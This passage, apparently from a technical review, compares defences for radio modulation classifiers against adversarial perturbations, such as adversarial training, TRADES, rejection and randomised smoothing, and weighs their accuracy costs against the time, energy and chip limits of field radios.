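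Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training on attacked signals alone, and conclude that such defences are unsuitable for reliable radio systems. That explanation fits adversarial training but not TRADES, whose first term, in their own formula, uses clean signals. They also do not say which value of β they used for TRADES, so their result covers a single unknown setting and does not show how accuracy changes with β.

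Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of the inputs carries a perturbation, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · accuracy under attack

A defence beats ordinary training when p exceeds

clean points lost / (clean points lost + points gained under attack)

For adversarial training this is 27.92 / 74.62, or about 37%. For TRADES it is 6.65 / 46.09, or about 14%. By the same calculation, adversarial training beats TRADES only if attackers perturb more than 75% of inputs. TRADES is therefore the best of the three when attackers perturb between 14% and 75% of inputs.

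These thresholds differ widely between experiments. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) tested adversarial training on RadioML 2018.01A at all its SNR levels, including the very noisy ones, using a plain convolutional network and a residual network (ResNet). *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) used its own generated signals in 20 modulation schemes, with SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. Both studies used perturbations 20 dB below the signal and received funding from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. The last column below applies the break-even formula to their results.

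| Experiment with adversarial training | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 94.2% → 66.3% | 3.7% → 50.4% | 37% |
| Maroto and colleagues, 2021, plain network | 45.2% → 37.2% | 5.1% → 25.1% | 29% |
| Maroto and colleagues, 2021, ResNet | 60.8% → 36.1% | 17.7% → 32.5% | 63% |
| Maroto and colleagues, 2022, noise only | 85.9% → 57.4% | 19.5% → 54.7% | 45% |
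| Maroto and colleagues, 2022, noise and fading | 78.3% → 50.7% | 18.9% → 47.2% | 49% |

Before adversarial training, the ResNet's clean accuracy was more than 15 points higher than the plain network's. Afterwards it was slightly lower, so the defence removed the benefit of the better design.

A weaker attack raises the break-even share further. A second test in *SafeAMC* added noise on top of the perturbation, as a real link would. The undefended ResNet's accuracy under attack rose from 17.7% to 25.1%, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy barely changed, which puts the break-even share at 76%. Since real channels usually weaken a perturbation, calculations that assume a perfect channel probably overstate the benefit of adversarial training.

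### Unequal errors and attackers who choose their moment

The break-even formula gives every error the same weight. A radio that misses a jammer may lose its link at a critical moment, while a false alarm may only make it change channel unnecessarily. But false alarms can do more harm in total if they are so frequent that operators stop trusting the monitor.

Suppose an error on an attacked signal costs k times as much as an error on a clean one. The break-even point then satisfies

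p / (1 − p) = clean points lost / (k · points gained under attack)

With the HyperAdv figures, this gives the following thresholds.

| Cost of an error on an attacked signal (k) | Adversarial training pays above | TRADES pays above |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of an ordinary error | 86% | 63% |
| The same | 37% | 14% |
| 10 times | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 100 times | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The choice of defence depends more on the consequences of errors than on a few points of accuracy. Those consequences vary between users. A radio looking for a free channel loses nothing by mistaking 16QAM for 64QAM, because the channel is occupied in either case. An eavesdropper who makes the same mistake cannot demodulate the signal.

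Attackers choose which windows to perturb, and one might perturb only the 1% on which a decision depends. If all errors count equally, the formula favours the ordinary network by a wide margin. Yet that network would classify about 4% of the decisive windows correctly, against 43% for TRADES. TRADES is the better choice if an error in a decisive window matters at least 17 times as much as an error elsewhere. For adversarial training, the threshold is 59 times.

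Such an attacker is technically plausible. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) simulated an attacker who transmits intermittently to avoid detection. The target classifier distinguished WiFi, LTE and 5G signals in windows of 512 samples. Even when 300 samples of the perturbation were missing, the attack did more damage than random noise of equal power.

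The defence can also change p. An opponent who expects a perturbation to fail has less reason to send it, since transmitting uses power and may give away their position. A robust classifier might therefore face few attacks, and counting them afterwards would make its robustness look unnecessary.

### Why clean accuracy is scarcer in radio

A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so its label remains correct. A radio signal's label records the modulation scheme the sender used, but noise can make the received samples fit another scheme better.

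In simple cases, the best possible answer has a formula. If the receiver knows the channel and the only disturbance is Gaussian noise, the likelihood of scheme M is, apart from a factor common to all schemes,

Πₜ (1/|M|) Σₛ exp( −|rₜ − s|² / 2σ² )

Here rₜ is the t-th received symbol, s runs over the points of the scheme, |M| is the number of points, and σ² is the noise power in each of I and Q. Each factor is large when the received symbol lies close to one of the scheme's points. Dividing by |M| offsets the advantage of dense schemes, which have a point near almost any received symbol. If all schemes are equally common, choosing the scheme with the highest likelihood gives the best average accuracy any classifier can reach, but it still makes mistakes when noise is strong.

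Dense modulation schemes have little space between neighbouring points, only 0.31 for 64QAM at a signal power of 1. At an SNR of 10 dB, with one sample per symbol, noise typically shifts I and Q by 0.22 each, more than half that distance. A classifier can still succeed by combining many symbols, but each contributes only weak evidence.

A perturbation can use up the remaining margin. Moving every point of a noise-free 16QAM signal onto the nearest point of 64QAM takes shifts of 0.13 to 0.15 in I and Q, a perturbation 14 dB below the signal. Moving each point only halfway leaves the symbols midway between the two schemes and needs a perturbation of only −20 dB, the strength that Maroto and colleagues used. Between 64QAM and 256QAM, both in RadioML 2018.01A, reaching the midway position takes about −26 dB, which is weaker than the −23 dB the HyperAdv attacker could use if the signals have power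 1. The ideal classifier would not necessarily switch at the midpoint, because it also accounts for the number of points in each scheme, but its margin would be much smaller there.

Some of the errors an attack causes may therefore be reasonable answers. Maroto and colleagues suspected this when they adversarially trained a network on RadioML 2016.10A. The network could no longer distinguish 16QAM from 64QAM, even on clean signals, and gave nearly the same answer for both. They believe the perturbation had changed one class into the other. Training then forces the network to label a signal as 16QAM when it looks more like 64QAM, which makes the network less accurate on clean signals too.

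They propose setting a different perturbation limit for each modulation scheme, based partly on which other schemes the classifier has to recognise. The HyperAdv experiments applied one limit to all 24 schemes, so part of the 28-point loss could come from dense schemes that the perturbation made hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy by scheme, so their results don't show how large that part is.

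The HyperAdv experiments excluded weak signals, for which noise already lowers accuracy the most and a further loss is hardest to tolerate. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler included weak signals when they tested their own defence, and its loss of clean accuracy was most noticeable at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

### What robust networks learn

Maroto and colleagues argue that adversarial training has a benefit as well as lowering accuracy. They attribute part of an ordinary network's accuracy on clean signals to accidental patterns in the training data that have little to do with modulation.

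Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, made a test set of 16 digital modulation schemes at an SNR of 20 dB, where noise was hardly a problem. An ordinary network classified every clean test signal correctly, but a PGD perturbation 20 dB below the signal cut its accuracy to 4.8%.

*SafeAMC*, by the same researchers, plotted symbols before and after perturbations meant to make a network report BPSK. If a network relied on the same features as the ideal classifier, the symbols should move towards the two BPSK points. They did so for the adversarially trained network, at least along the Q axis, but moved in seemingly random directions for the ordinary one. A perturbed QPSK signal fooled the ordinary network but not the adversarially trained one, even though the perturbation for the adversarially trained network moved the symbols further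 towards BPSK.

The published plots illustrate the idea with only two signals, so they don't show how general it is. Maroto and colleagues expect networks that use such features to work better on unfamiliar channels, but did not test this. If they are right, laboratory figures overstate how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the clean test signals come from the same source as the training signals. An ordinary network could lose much of its accuracy advantage on a real link, where the accidental patterns it relies on no longer hold.

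Returning to hand-built features would not avoid the problem. *On the benefits of robust models* also tested a conventional classifier based on higher-order cumulants, statistics that describe the shape of a constellation. On four modulation schemes it reached 97.7% clean accuracy, but a perturbation at −20 dB reduced it to 25%, the same as guessing, while the plain convolutional network's accuracy was 48.5%.

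### Treating suspect signals separately

Adversarial training affects accuracy on clean signals because the same network handles both clean and attacked ones. Several defences try to limit the loss of accuracy by handling suspect signals differently.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler propose a two-step form of adversarial training. They found that training a classifier against one strength of perturbation helped only when the attacker used a similar strength. Against a much weaker attack, the retrained classifier could do worse than the original. Their defence therefore first estimates which of four perturbation strengths, including zero, a signal carries, and then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimator was right 72% of the time and within one level 97% of the time.

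They tested this on RadioML 2016.10A with perturbations computed in a single gradient step. At high SNR, the defended network's clean accuracy was about 76%, a little below the undefended network's. Its accuracy was about 60% even under an attack strong enough to reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 10%. The loss in clean accuracy was much smaller than in the HyperAdv test, though the data, network and attack all differed.

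The protection depended on knowing the type of attack. Against DeepFool, an attack that finds the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, the defence had an advantage of only about 8%. Retraining on DeepFool perturbations raised accuracy to 57%. More seriously, the simulated attacker stole the original network, not the retrained classifiers. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler report no adaptive attack on the estimator and classifiers together, so the 60% could fall against an opponent who knows about both.

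A separate group, based mainly at Loughborough University, lets the classifier reject suspect signals. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) found that the difference between a clean and a perturbed signal grows as the signals pass through the network's layers, while the difference caused by random noise of the same power does not grow in this way. They feed the last layer's output into a support vector machine, a conventional classifier, which gives each modulation scheme a score. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal.

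They set the threshold to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly. They scored a rejection as wrong on a clean signal and correct on an attacked one, so their accuracy under attack is not comparable with HyperAdv's, where only the right modulation counts.

Rejection also lowers clean accuracy. If the ordinary HyperAdv network rejected 10% of clean signals, it would still classify between 84.2% and 90% of all clean signals correctly, depending on how many of the rejected ones it would have misclassified anyway. That is a loss of 4 to 10 points, similar to the loss with TRADES.

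Whether rejecting a signal counts as a successful defence depends on what the attacker wants. An eavesdropper whose classifier rejects a signal avoids trying to decode it with the wrong scheme, and learns that the sender may be hiding something. But a sender who only wants to keep the eavesdropper from identifying the modulation has succeeded whether the classifier gives a wrong answer or none. A radio that needs an immediate decision also has to fall back on some other method when its classifier rejects a signal.

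The group later combined rejection with a gentler form of adversarial training. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, first published in a journal in 2022, give each training signal i its own perturbation limit εᵢ. The limit grows only while the network still classifies the perturbed signal correctly, so signals close to a boundary between classes receive small perturbations. The training label also becomes less certain as the limit grows:

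ỹᵢ = (1 − c·εᵢ)·yᵢ + c·εᵢ·u

Here yᵢ is the usual label, which puts all the weight on one scheme, u spreads the weight over the schemes, and c is a constant. This is a form of label smoothing, which discourages overconfident scores. It directly addresses the problem with 16QAM and 64QAM, because the network no longer has to give a confident answer for a heavily perturbed signal.

The evaluation was stricter than most. The attacker knew both the network and the support vector machine, and used gradients through both to find signals that the system would misclassify but still accept. The team also built a stronger attack against a rival defence, whose original test had left out its anomaly detector. Their combination outperformed both that rival and their own earlier system. The test used 1,000 signals from RadioML 2016.10A, all at an SNR of 10 dB, so it does not show how the method performs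 on weaker signals.

More recent work uses explanations of a network's decisions to repair its input. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that begins with a detector with an attention layer, which weighs the relationships between different moments in the signal. Signals that appear clean go to the original classifier. For the rest, the system estimates how much each point in the window helps or hurts the correct answer, using the Shapley value, which is a point's average contribution over all combinations of the other points. The system then deletes the most harmful positions and retrains the classifier on the shortened, attacked signals.

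The detector recognised about 97% of clean signals as clean, so even if the defence misclassified all the others, clean accuracy would fall by no more than about three percentage points. Against the strongest PGD attack in the test, the full defence improved accuracy by about 34% over the undefended network, and it was more robust than plain adversarial training to larger perturbations.

The method needs information that many military receivers would lack. To find the harmful positions, Dong and colleagues used 330 signals with known modulation that had suffered the same attack as the signals to be classified. A friendly sender could transmit such signals, but a monitor listening to an opponent has no way to obtain them. Using only 40 labelled signals made little difference against weaker attacks but lowered accuracy by almost nine points against the strongest. The tests did not include an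 attack computed against the detector and the classifier together, so the small loss of clean accuracy may come with less protection than the results suggest.

### A law or a product of training choices

An invented example shows how some loss can be unavoidable. Suppose a window contains 1,024 independent hints about the modulation, each with an average value of 0.05 in favour of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. Adding them up gives the right answer 94.5% of the time. An attacker who can shift every hint by 0.1 towards the wrong answer lowers the average to −0.05 and accuracy to 5.5%.

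If there is also one strong clue, with an average of 1 and the same scatter, a classifier that uses only that clue is right 84% of the time, and still 82% after a shift of 0.1. It is far more robust, but ignoring the weak hints lowers its clean accuracy by ten points. Better training cannot remove this conflict, because the hints that add clean accuracy are also the easiest to corrupt. The example matches the earlier finding by Flowers and colleagues that longer windows helped a classifier on clean signals and hurt it under strong attack.

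The size of the conflict depends on the attacker's strength. If the attacker can shift each hint by only 0.025, a perturbation 12 dB weaker, the weak hints alone still give 79% accuracy under attack, so there is little reason to ignore them.

There is also good evidence that training choices account for much of the measured loss. With the same network, data and attack, TRADES scored 21 points higher than adversarial training on clean data and only seven points lower under attack. Training against stronger perturbations can also make a model worse. In *SafeAMC*, a ResNet trained against perturbations at −15 dB did worse than one trained at −20 dB in every test, including attacks at −15 dB.

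Better labels also reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy in the 2022 experiments by Maroto and colleagues. Because they generated the signals themselves, they knew the channel and could calculate the ideal classifier's probabilities. They used these as labels, so a noisy signal might be labelled 60% 16QAM and 40% 64QAM. During adversarial training, they calculated the probabilities for the perturbed signal. The trained network did not need information about the channel.

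| Training, noise only | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual labels | 85.87% | 19.51% |
| Ordinary, ideal probabilities | 86.59% | 27.30% |
| Adversarial, usual labels | 57.36% | 54.71% |
| Adversarial, misleading signals removed | 64.50% | 58.44% |
| Adversarial, ideal probabilities | 67.01% | 59.44% |

With adversarial training, the better labels raised clean accuracy by almost ten points and accuracy under attack by almost five. Since both rose, the usual method had not reached a fundamental limit where neither could improve without worsening the other. In ordinary training, the labels made little difference to clean accuracy, which suggests that adversarial training is especially sensitive to labels that mark ambiguous signals as certain.

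The improvement was smaller when the signals also suffered from fading. Clean accuracy rose from 50.74% to 54.10%, and accuracy under attack did not improve. Even without fading, the best adversarially trained network was still almost 20 points less accurate on clean signals than an ordinarily trained one. Nobody has shown how much of that gap further changes to training could close. Zhang and colleagues report that HyperAdv, their own defence with changing weights, loses no clean accuracy, and one signal denoiser's developers claim that it improves clean accuracy.

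Researchers can settle this question for radio signals in a way they cannot for photographs. When the signals are synthetic and the channel is known, they can calculate the ideal classifier's output before and after a perturbation, and so estimate how often the most likely class changes. Errors on signals whose most likely class stays the same would then come from the network or its training. Maroto and colleagues already compute the necessary probabilities for their labels, but they do not report this comparison.

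## Time, energy and memory in a field radio

Adversarial training and TRADES change the values of a network's weights but not their number, so the trained network runs as fast as one trained normally. Training takes longer, though, because each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Adding ten PGD steps to each training step makes training roughly eleven times as long, so the 14-hour run that O'Shea and colleagues reported would take more than six days.

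Many other defences do extra work on every signal, which must fit within the radio's spare time, energy and memory. Public sources rarely give figures for these. A Microwave Journal article promoting an encryption product lists low power, limited processors and limited memory among the constraints on battlefield radios, but gives no amounts. The time limits are easier to estimate because they follow from sampling rates, movement and how military radios change frequency.

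### Samples, channels and hops

At 20 million samples per second, a window of 1,024 samples lasts 51 microseconds (µs). To keep up, a receiver's throughput (classifications per second) must match the rate at which windows arrive, but its latency (the delay before each answer) can be longer than one window. A chip that processes four windows at once, each at a different stage, can spend 204 µs on each and still keep up.

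The radio channel changes on a different timescale. When a vehicle moves, reflections from different directions shift in frequency by different amounts, up to the Doppler shift

f_D = v · f / c

where v is the speed, f the carrier frequency and c the speed of light. The channel changes as these reflections drift in and out of step. A common rule of thumb puts the coherence time, for which the channel stays roughly the same, at 0.42 / f_D. At 100 km/h and 2.4 GHz, the Doppler shift is 222 Hz and the coherence time 1.9 milliseconds (ms). Other rules give anything from 0.8 to 4.5 ms, so this is only an order of magnitude.

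Researchers often test on much slower channels. *RFSoC Modulation Classification With Streaming CNN* (MacLellan, Crockett and Stewart, 2024) simulated a 700 MHz transmitter moving at 1.7 m/s, about walking pace. This gives a Doppler shift of 4 Hz, and the channel stays the same for about a tenth of a second.

Many military radios also change frequency constantly, which makes them harder to jam or follow. Published descriptions of SINCGARS, a family of US combat radios, usually give a rate of about 111 hops per second, or about 9 ms on each frequency. Link 16, a data link for NATO aircraft and ships, sends pulses of 6.4 µs and hops every 13 µs, or about 77,000 times a second.

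| | Duration | Samples at 20 million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 pulse | 6.4 µs | 128 |
| Window of 1,024 samples | 51 µs | 1,024 |
| Coherence time at 100 km/h and 2.4 GHz | 1.9 ms | 38,000 |
| SINCGARS hop | 9 ms | 180,000 |
| Coherence time at walking pace and 700 MHz | 0.1 s | 2 million |

A network that needs 1,024 samples cannot classify a single Link 16 pulse at this sampling rate, however fast it runs. A receiver that samples only one 25 kHz channel, at 50,000 samples per second, has the same problem with SINCGARS because it collects only 450 samples per hop.

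The coherence time and the hop time are deadlines only for some tasks. A defence or attack that measures the channel has to finish well within the coherence time. A modulation classifier doesn't, because a signal's modulation stays the same when the channel changes. A jammer has to act before a hop ends to hit that hop, but a monitor that only logs signals can finish later.

### FPGAs and graphics processors

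Soltani, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time and Embedded Deep Learning on FPGA for RF Signal Classification*, ran one classifier on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and, for comparison, on two of Nvidia's small Jetson computers, which contain graphics processors (GPUs). The network took 900 I/Q samples and classified them as noise or one of six modulation schemes. It had hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons and about 182,000 weights. The US Army Research Office partly funded the work.

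The FPGA needed 24 µs and 28 microjoules (µJ) per classification. The more powerful Jetson, the AGX Xavier, needed 3.6 ms and 36 millijoules (mJ), or 150 times the time and about 1,300 times the energy. Accuracy was 94% on the FPGA and 95% on the GPUs.

At 24 µs per window, the FPGA can process 37.5 million samples per second, almost twice the 20 million in the example above. It would take 80 Xaviers to keep up with that example. The figures imply that the FPGA draws 1.15 watts and each Xavier draws 10 watts, so an assumed 50 watt-hour battery would run the FPGA for 43 hours or one Xavier for 5 hours. The FPGA's power is an estimate from design software and excludes the rest of the radio.

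Soltani and colleagues suggest that the unused part of the chip could hold another classifier. It would have to be smaller or use a different kind of memory, because their design already uses 58% of the chip's logic and 82% of the memory within that logic. A defence that runs a second network of the same size beside the first would have the same difficulty.

The GPU's poor result probably has little to do with its computing power. It took 3.6 ms to perform 182,000 multiplications, thousands of times longer than 512 processor cores need in principle. Most of that time presumably went into moving data and starting each calculation. GPUs work efficiently on large batches. *Real-time Automatic Modulation Classification using RFSoC* (Tridgell, Boland and colleagues, 2020) reported that a desktop GPU using large batches peaked at about 30,000 classifications per second, enough to classify every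 window at 20 million samples per second. But a batch of 256 windows takes 13 ms to arrive, and by then a SINCGARS radio has changed frequency.

Nvidia has since replaced the Xavier with faster models, so the details of the 2019 comparison are out of date. Faster GPUs don't necessarily remove the delay, though. In 2025, *Cyclo-AMC*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, timed a residual network with 590,000 weights on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop GPU. The network still took 3.4 ms per signal and used a tiny fraction of the GPU's capacity. It ran in a general-purpose software framework, and more specialised software would probably be faster.

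### Streaming designs

The fastest FPGA designs give every layer of the network its own circuits and pass samples through them continuously. Tridgell and colleagues processed 500 million samples per second this way, so a 1,024-sample window lasted 2 µs. Their chip completed 488,000 classifications per second and gave each answer 8 µs after the window's first sample. The live test was easy, with four modulation schemes sent through a cable without added noise. *FPGA Based Deep Learning Accelerator for RF Applications* (2021), presented at a military communications conference, reports 585,000 classifications per second.

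Jentzsch, Umuroglu and colleagues (2022), in *RadioML Meets FINN*, also built a streaming classifier, a small network with 160,000 weights and, according to Wu and colleagues, a latency of 11.7 µs. When Wu and colleagues retrained it on a different dataset, it reached 81.7% accuracy, against 93.8% for their own system. Their system measures periodic patterns in the signal, which generalise better to unfamiliar channels, and then applies the residual network. On a recent AMD chip with many small processors for machine learning, it took 1.80 ms and used 18.8 mJ. It was therefore about twelve points more accurate on clean signals but took about 150 times as long. A designer with a millisecond to spare might prefer to use it to improve clean accuracy rather than to run a defence.

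Fingerprinting can also run on small chips. Peng, Lederman and colleagues (2021), in *A Photonic-Circuits-Inspired Compact Network*, identified 30 ZigBee radios of the same model with 95.9% accuracy on a cheap FPGA board. An earlier network from the US Naval Research Laboratory, with 322,602 weights, did not fit into the board's memory. The replacement had 6,302 weights and was about as accurate on clean signals, but it was less robust to noise. Its accuracy began to fall at an SNR of about 15 dB, while the larger network's began to fall at about 10 dB.

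| Classifier | Hardware | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tridgell and colleagues | Large FPGA with radio converters | 8 µs | Not given |
| Jentzsch and colleagues | FPGA | 11.7 µs | Not given |
| Soltani and colleagues | Large FPGA | 24 µs | 28 µJ |
| Peng and colleagues (fingerprinting) | Small FPGA | 219 µs | 15 µJ |
| Wu and colleagues | AMD Versal AI Edge | 1.80 ms | 18.8 mJ |
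| Soltani and colleagues | Jetson AGX Xavier | 3.6 ms | 36 mJ |
| Soltani and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 4.1 ms | 21 mJ |

The networks and tasks differ, so the table shows the range of costs and is not a ranking of the chips.

### What one small addition costs

*Bit-Accurate FPGA Evaluation of Learned Feature Gating* (Senthilvelan and Abeykoon, July 2026) measured the overhead of adding one small component to a classifier on a Cyclone V, a low-cost FPGA. The classifier reduces each 128-sample window from RadioML 2016.10A to 32 features and feeds these to a small network. The added component is a learned gate that uses all 32 features to set how strongly it passes on each one. The gate is not a defence, but it does a similar job to the attention layer in the detector by Dong and colleagues.

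| | Without gate | With gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 5,643 | 6,699 | +18.7% |
| Clock cycles per window | 24,234 | 27,374 | +3,140 |
| Time at 50 MHz | 485 µs | 547 µs | +63 µs |
| Multiplier blocks | 17 | 21 | +4 |
| Accuracy, weights rounded after training | 47.0% | 46.3% | −0.8 points |
| Accuracy, rounding included in training | 46.9% | 46.3% | −0.6 points |

Accuracy was low because the test included very weak signals, and it levelled off at 75–77% on strong ones. The gate lowered accuracy in all four matched comparisons, although these covered only two training runs per version. Senthilvelan and Abeykoon suggest that the next layer could already rescale the features itself, so the gate added little. They did not measure power.

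The gate alone takes longer than a 1,024-sample window lasts at 20 million samples per second. It needs so many cycles because the chip performs its 1,056 multiplications one after another to save space. Doing them in parallel would save time but use more of the chip. Knowing how much time a defence adds is therefore of little use without knowing how much circuitry it uses.

### Fewer bits and fixed weights

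Engineers also save space and energy through quantisation, which means storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Ternary weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input and needs no multiplier. In the largest network that Tridgell and colleagues tested, ternary weights reduced storage from about 2.5 megabytes to 159 kilobytes.

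The effect on accuracy varies widely. The figures below are for strong signals, except those from Soltani and colleagues, which are averages over several signal strengths.

| Reduced precision | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Soltani and colleagues, 16-bit | 95% | 94% |
| MacLellan and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 80% | 76% |
| MacLellan and colleagues, 8-bit weights | 80% | 70% |
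| MacLellan and colleagues, 4-bit weights | 80% | 63% |
| Tridgell and colleagues, ternary weights | 90.9% | 82.1% |
| Tridgell and colleagues, ternary weights and one-bit signals between layers | 90.9% | 75.9% |
| Tridgell and colleagues, ternary weights and more bits in later layers | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The version with more bits in later layers needed hardly any extra circuitry. Pooling leaves the later layers with fewer values to process, so their circuits would otherwise be idle most of the time. Tridgell and colleagues used that idle time for more precise arithmetic, but a defence could in principle use it instead.

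TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 6.65 points in the HyperAdv test, while Tridgell and colleagues accepted a loss of about ten points to fit their network on a fast chip. If losing ten points for speed is acceptable, losing fewer for robustness could be too, but a radio might incur both losses. Neither Tridgell and colleagues nor MacLellan and colleagues attacked their networks, so their results don't show how the losses combine.

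Low precision also lets designers build weights into the circuitry. In the design by Tridgell and colleagues, a convolutional weight of +1 becomes an addition, −1 a subtraction and 0 no connection. Software then finds sums that several filters share, so the chip computes them only once. This removed up to 55% of the arithmetic. Senthilvelan and Abeykoon's compiler likewise turned the weights into logic, and they had to compile each of their eight trained networks separately.

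Updating such a network in the field means loading a newly compiled circuit. That is impractical for a defence that updates itself on incoming signals, and more so for HyperAdv, whose weights change with every query. Keeping the weights in rewritable memory avoids the problem but loses some of the savings.

### Whether rounding removes a perturbation

Coarse rounding probably would not erase a small perturbation. Suppose a receiver rounds values between −1 and 1 to 16 levels, which are 0.133 apart, and an attacker raises every value by 0.05, the HyperAdv limit. If the values are evenly spread, most still round to the same level, but three in eight move up a full level, so the average shift is still 0.05.

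Experiments on image networks give mixed results on whether quantisation protects against attack. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that rounding the input is an effective defence, but that rounding the signals between layers makes a network more vulnerable. A perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, and rounding can remove it while it is small but enlarges it once it passes a certain size. Even with 5-bit precision, accuracy under attack fell by 25.3% in one test and 9.2% in another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) cites one earlier study that found no robust protection from quantisation and another that found quantised networks more robust than full-precision ones.

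Rounding can also make a defence look strong when the attack used to test it is weak. A tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the input. An adaptive attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient but still apply it when checking whether the attack works. Engineers use the same method of computing gradients to train low-precision networks.

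A different technique, vector quantisation, has shown encouraging results in radio. It replaces a whole group of numbers with the nearest entry in a learned list, and it does not require low-precision arithmetic. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) reports that this significantly improved robustness to white-box attacks. One version places the list inside the classifier, which should save time because the receiver doesn't have to reconstruct a cleaned signal first. These results don't show that an ordinary 8-bit or ternary network would be robust.

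### Which tasks are urgent

Many military uses of RFML don't need immediate results. An intelligence unit can record signals and analyse them later on large computers, using a defence that takes seconds per window. It can also try several classifiers, including some that did not exist when the sender computed its perturbation. The premise that tactical systems cannot run slow defences doesn't apply to this work.

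The deadlines below are estimates based on the timescales above, not published military requirements.

| Task | Rough deadline | What sets it | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam a Link 16 pulse after recognising it | Under 6 µs | Length of the pulse | Faster than any classifier above |
| Jam a SINCGARS hop after recognising it | A few milliseconds | Length of the hop | FPGA, perhaps a small GPU |
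| Adapt a transmission to the current channel | About 1 ms in a fast vehicle, up to 0.1 s on foot | Coherence time | FPGA, or a small GPU on foot |
| Check a transmitter's identity | Milliseconds to seconds | How long the network can delay access | FPGA or small GPU |
| Warn an operator about an unknown signal | About a second | Human reaction time | Small GPU |
| Analyse recordings or build a fingerprint library | Hours or days | The next mission | Data centre |

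Urgent tasks don't always need the most accurate classifier. At an SNR of 6 dB, the compact network by Tridgell and colleagues confused many dense modulation schemes, but it was almost 100% accurate when it only had to identify the family, such as phase-shift keying or QAM. A radio that only has to identify the family could use a small network, leaving more time for a defence.

Recording everything for later, however, produces a lot of data. If each I and Q value takes two bytes, 20 million samples per second produce 80 megabytes per second, or 288 gigabytes per hour. A vehicle could store that for a while but could not send it over a tactical link. At 16 kilobits per second, the usual data rate of a basic SINCGARS channel, even one window of 1,024 samples would take about two seconds to send.

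A monitor could instead classify every window quickly and run a slower defence only on suspicious ones. At 20 million samples per second, checking 1% of windows would mean 195 checks per second. At 3.6 ms each, these would keep a single Xavier busy about 70% of the time. But the fast, undefended classifier has to select those windows, so an attacker who can make a hostile signal look ordinary to it would avoid the slower check.

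## Randomised smoothing and signal purification at run time

Zhang and colleagues object to randomised smoothing and purification mainly because of the time and computation they require. This objection holds for some versions of both methods. Other versions need a thousand times less computation, and their main weaknesses have little to do with it.

### How smoothing produces a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

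g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is Gaussian noise

The noise has standard deviation σ and is drawn independently for each number in the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of x.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose f gives the leading class for a share p_A of the copies. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, Cohen and colleagues prove, that class keeps at least a share of

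Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 99% of copies agree, a shift of length σ leaves at least 91%, and a shift of 2σ leaves at least 63%. At 2.33σ the guaranteed share reaches 50%, and another class could win. In general, the answer cannot change within the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where p_B is the share of the runner-up. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which is the worst case and simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

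The proof assumes nothing about f and covers every perturbation shorter than R, including an adaptive one. This suits radio, because the guarantee depends only on the length of the perturbation at the receiver, whatever the attacker's channel, timing or knowledge. However, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a correct one.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. To predict, they classify n noisy copies of the input and count how often each class appears. They return the most common class if its lead is clear and abstain otherwise. To certify, they use 100 copies to pick the likely top class and then 100,000 new ones to estimate its share. They calculate the radius from a lower bound on that share, so that the radius is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

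Certification needs so many copies because even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A is 1. After n unanimous votes, the cautious bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius. The table below combines this limit with the time and energy used by the FPGA that Soltani and colleagues built, which are 24 µs and 28 µJ per classification. The abstention rates come from Cohen and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

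| Noisy copies | Time, one after another | Energy | Largest radius if all copies agree | Abstentions on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 ms | 2.8 mJ | 1.50σ | 12% |
| 1,000 | 24 ms | 28 mJ | 2.46σ | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 s | 0.28 J | 3.20σ | 1% |
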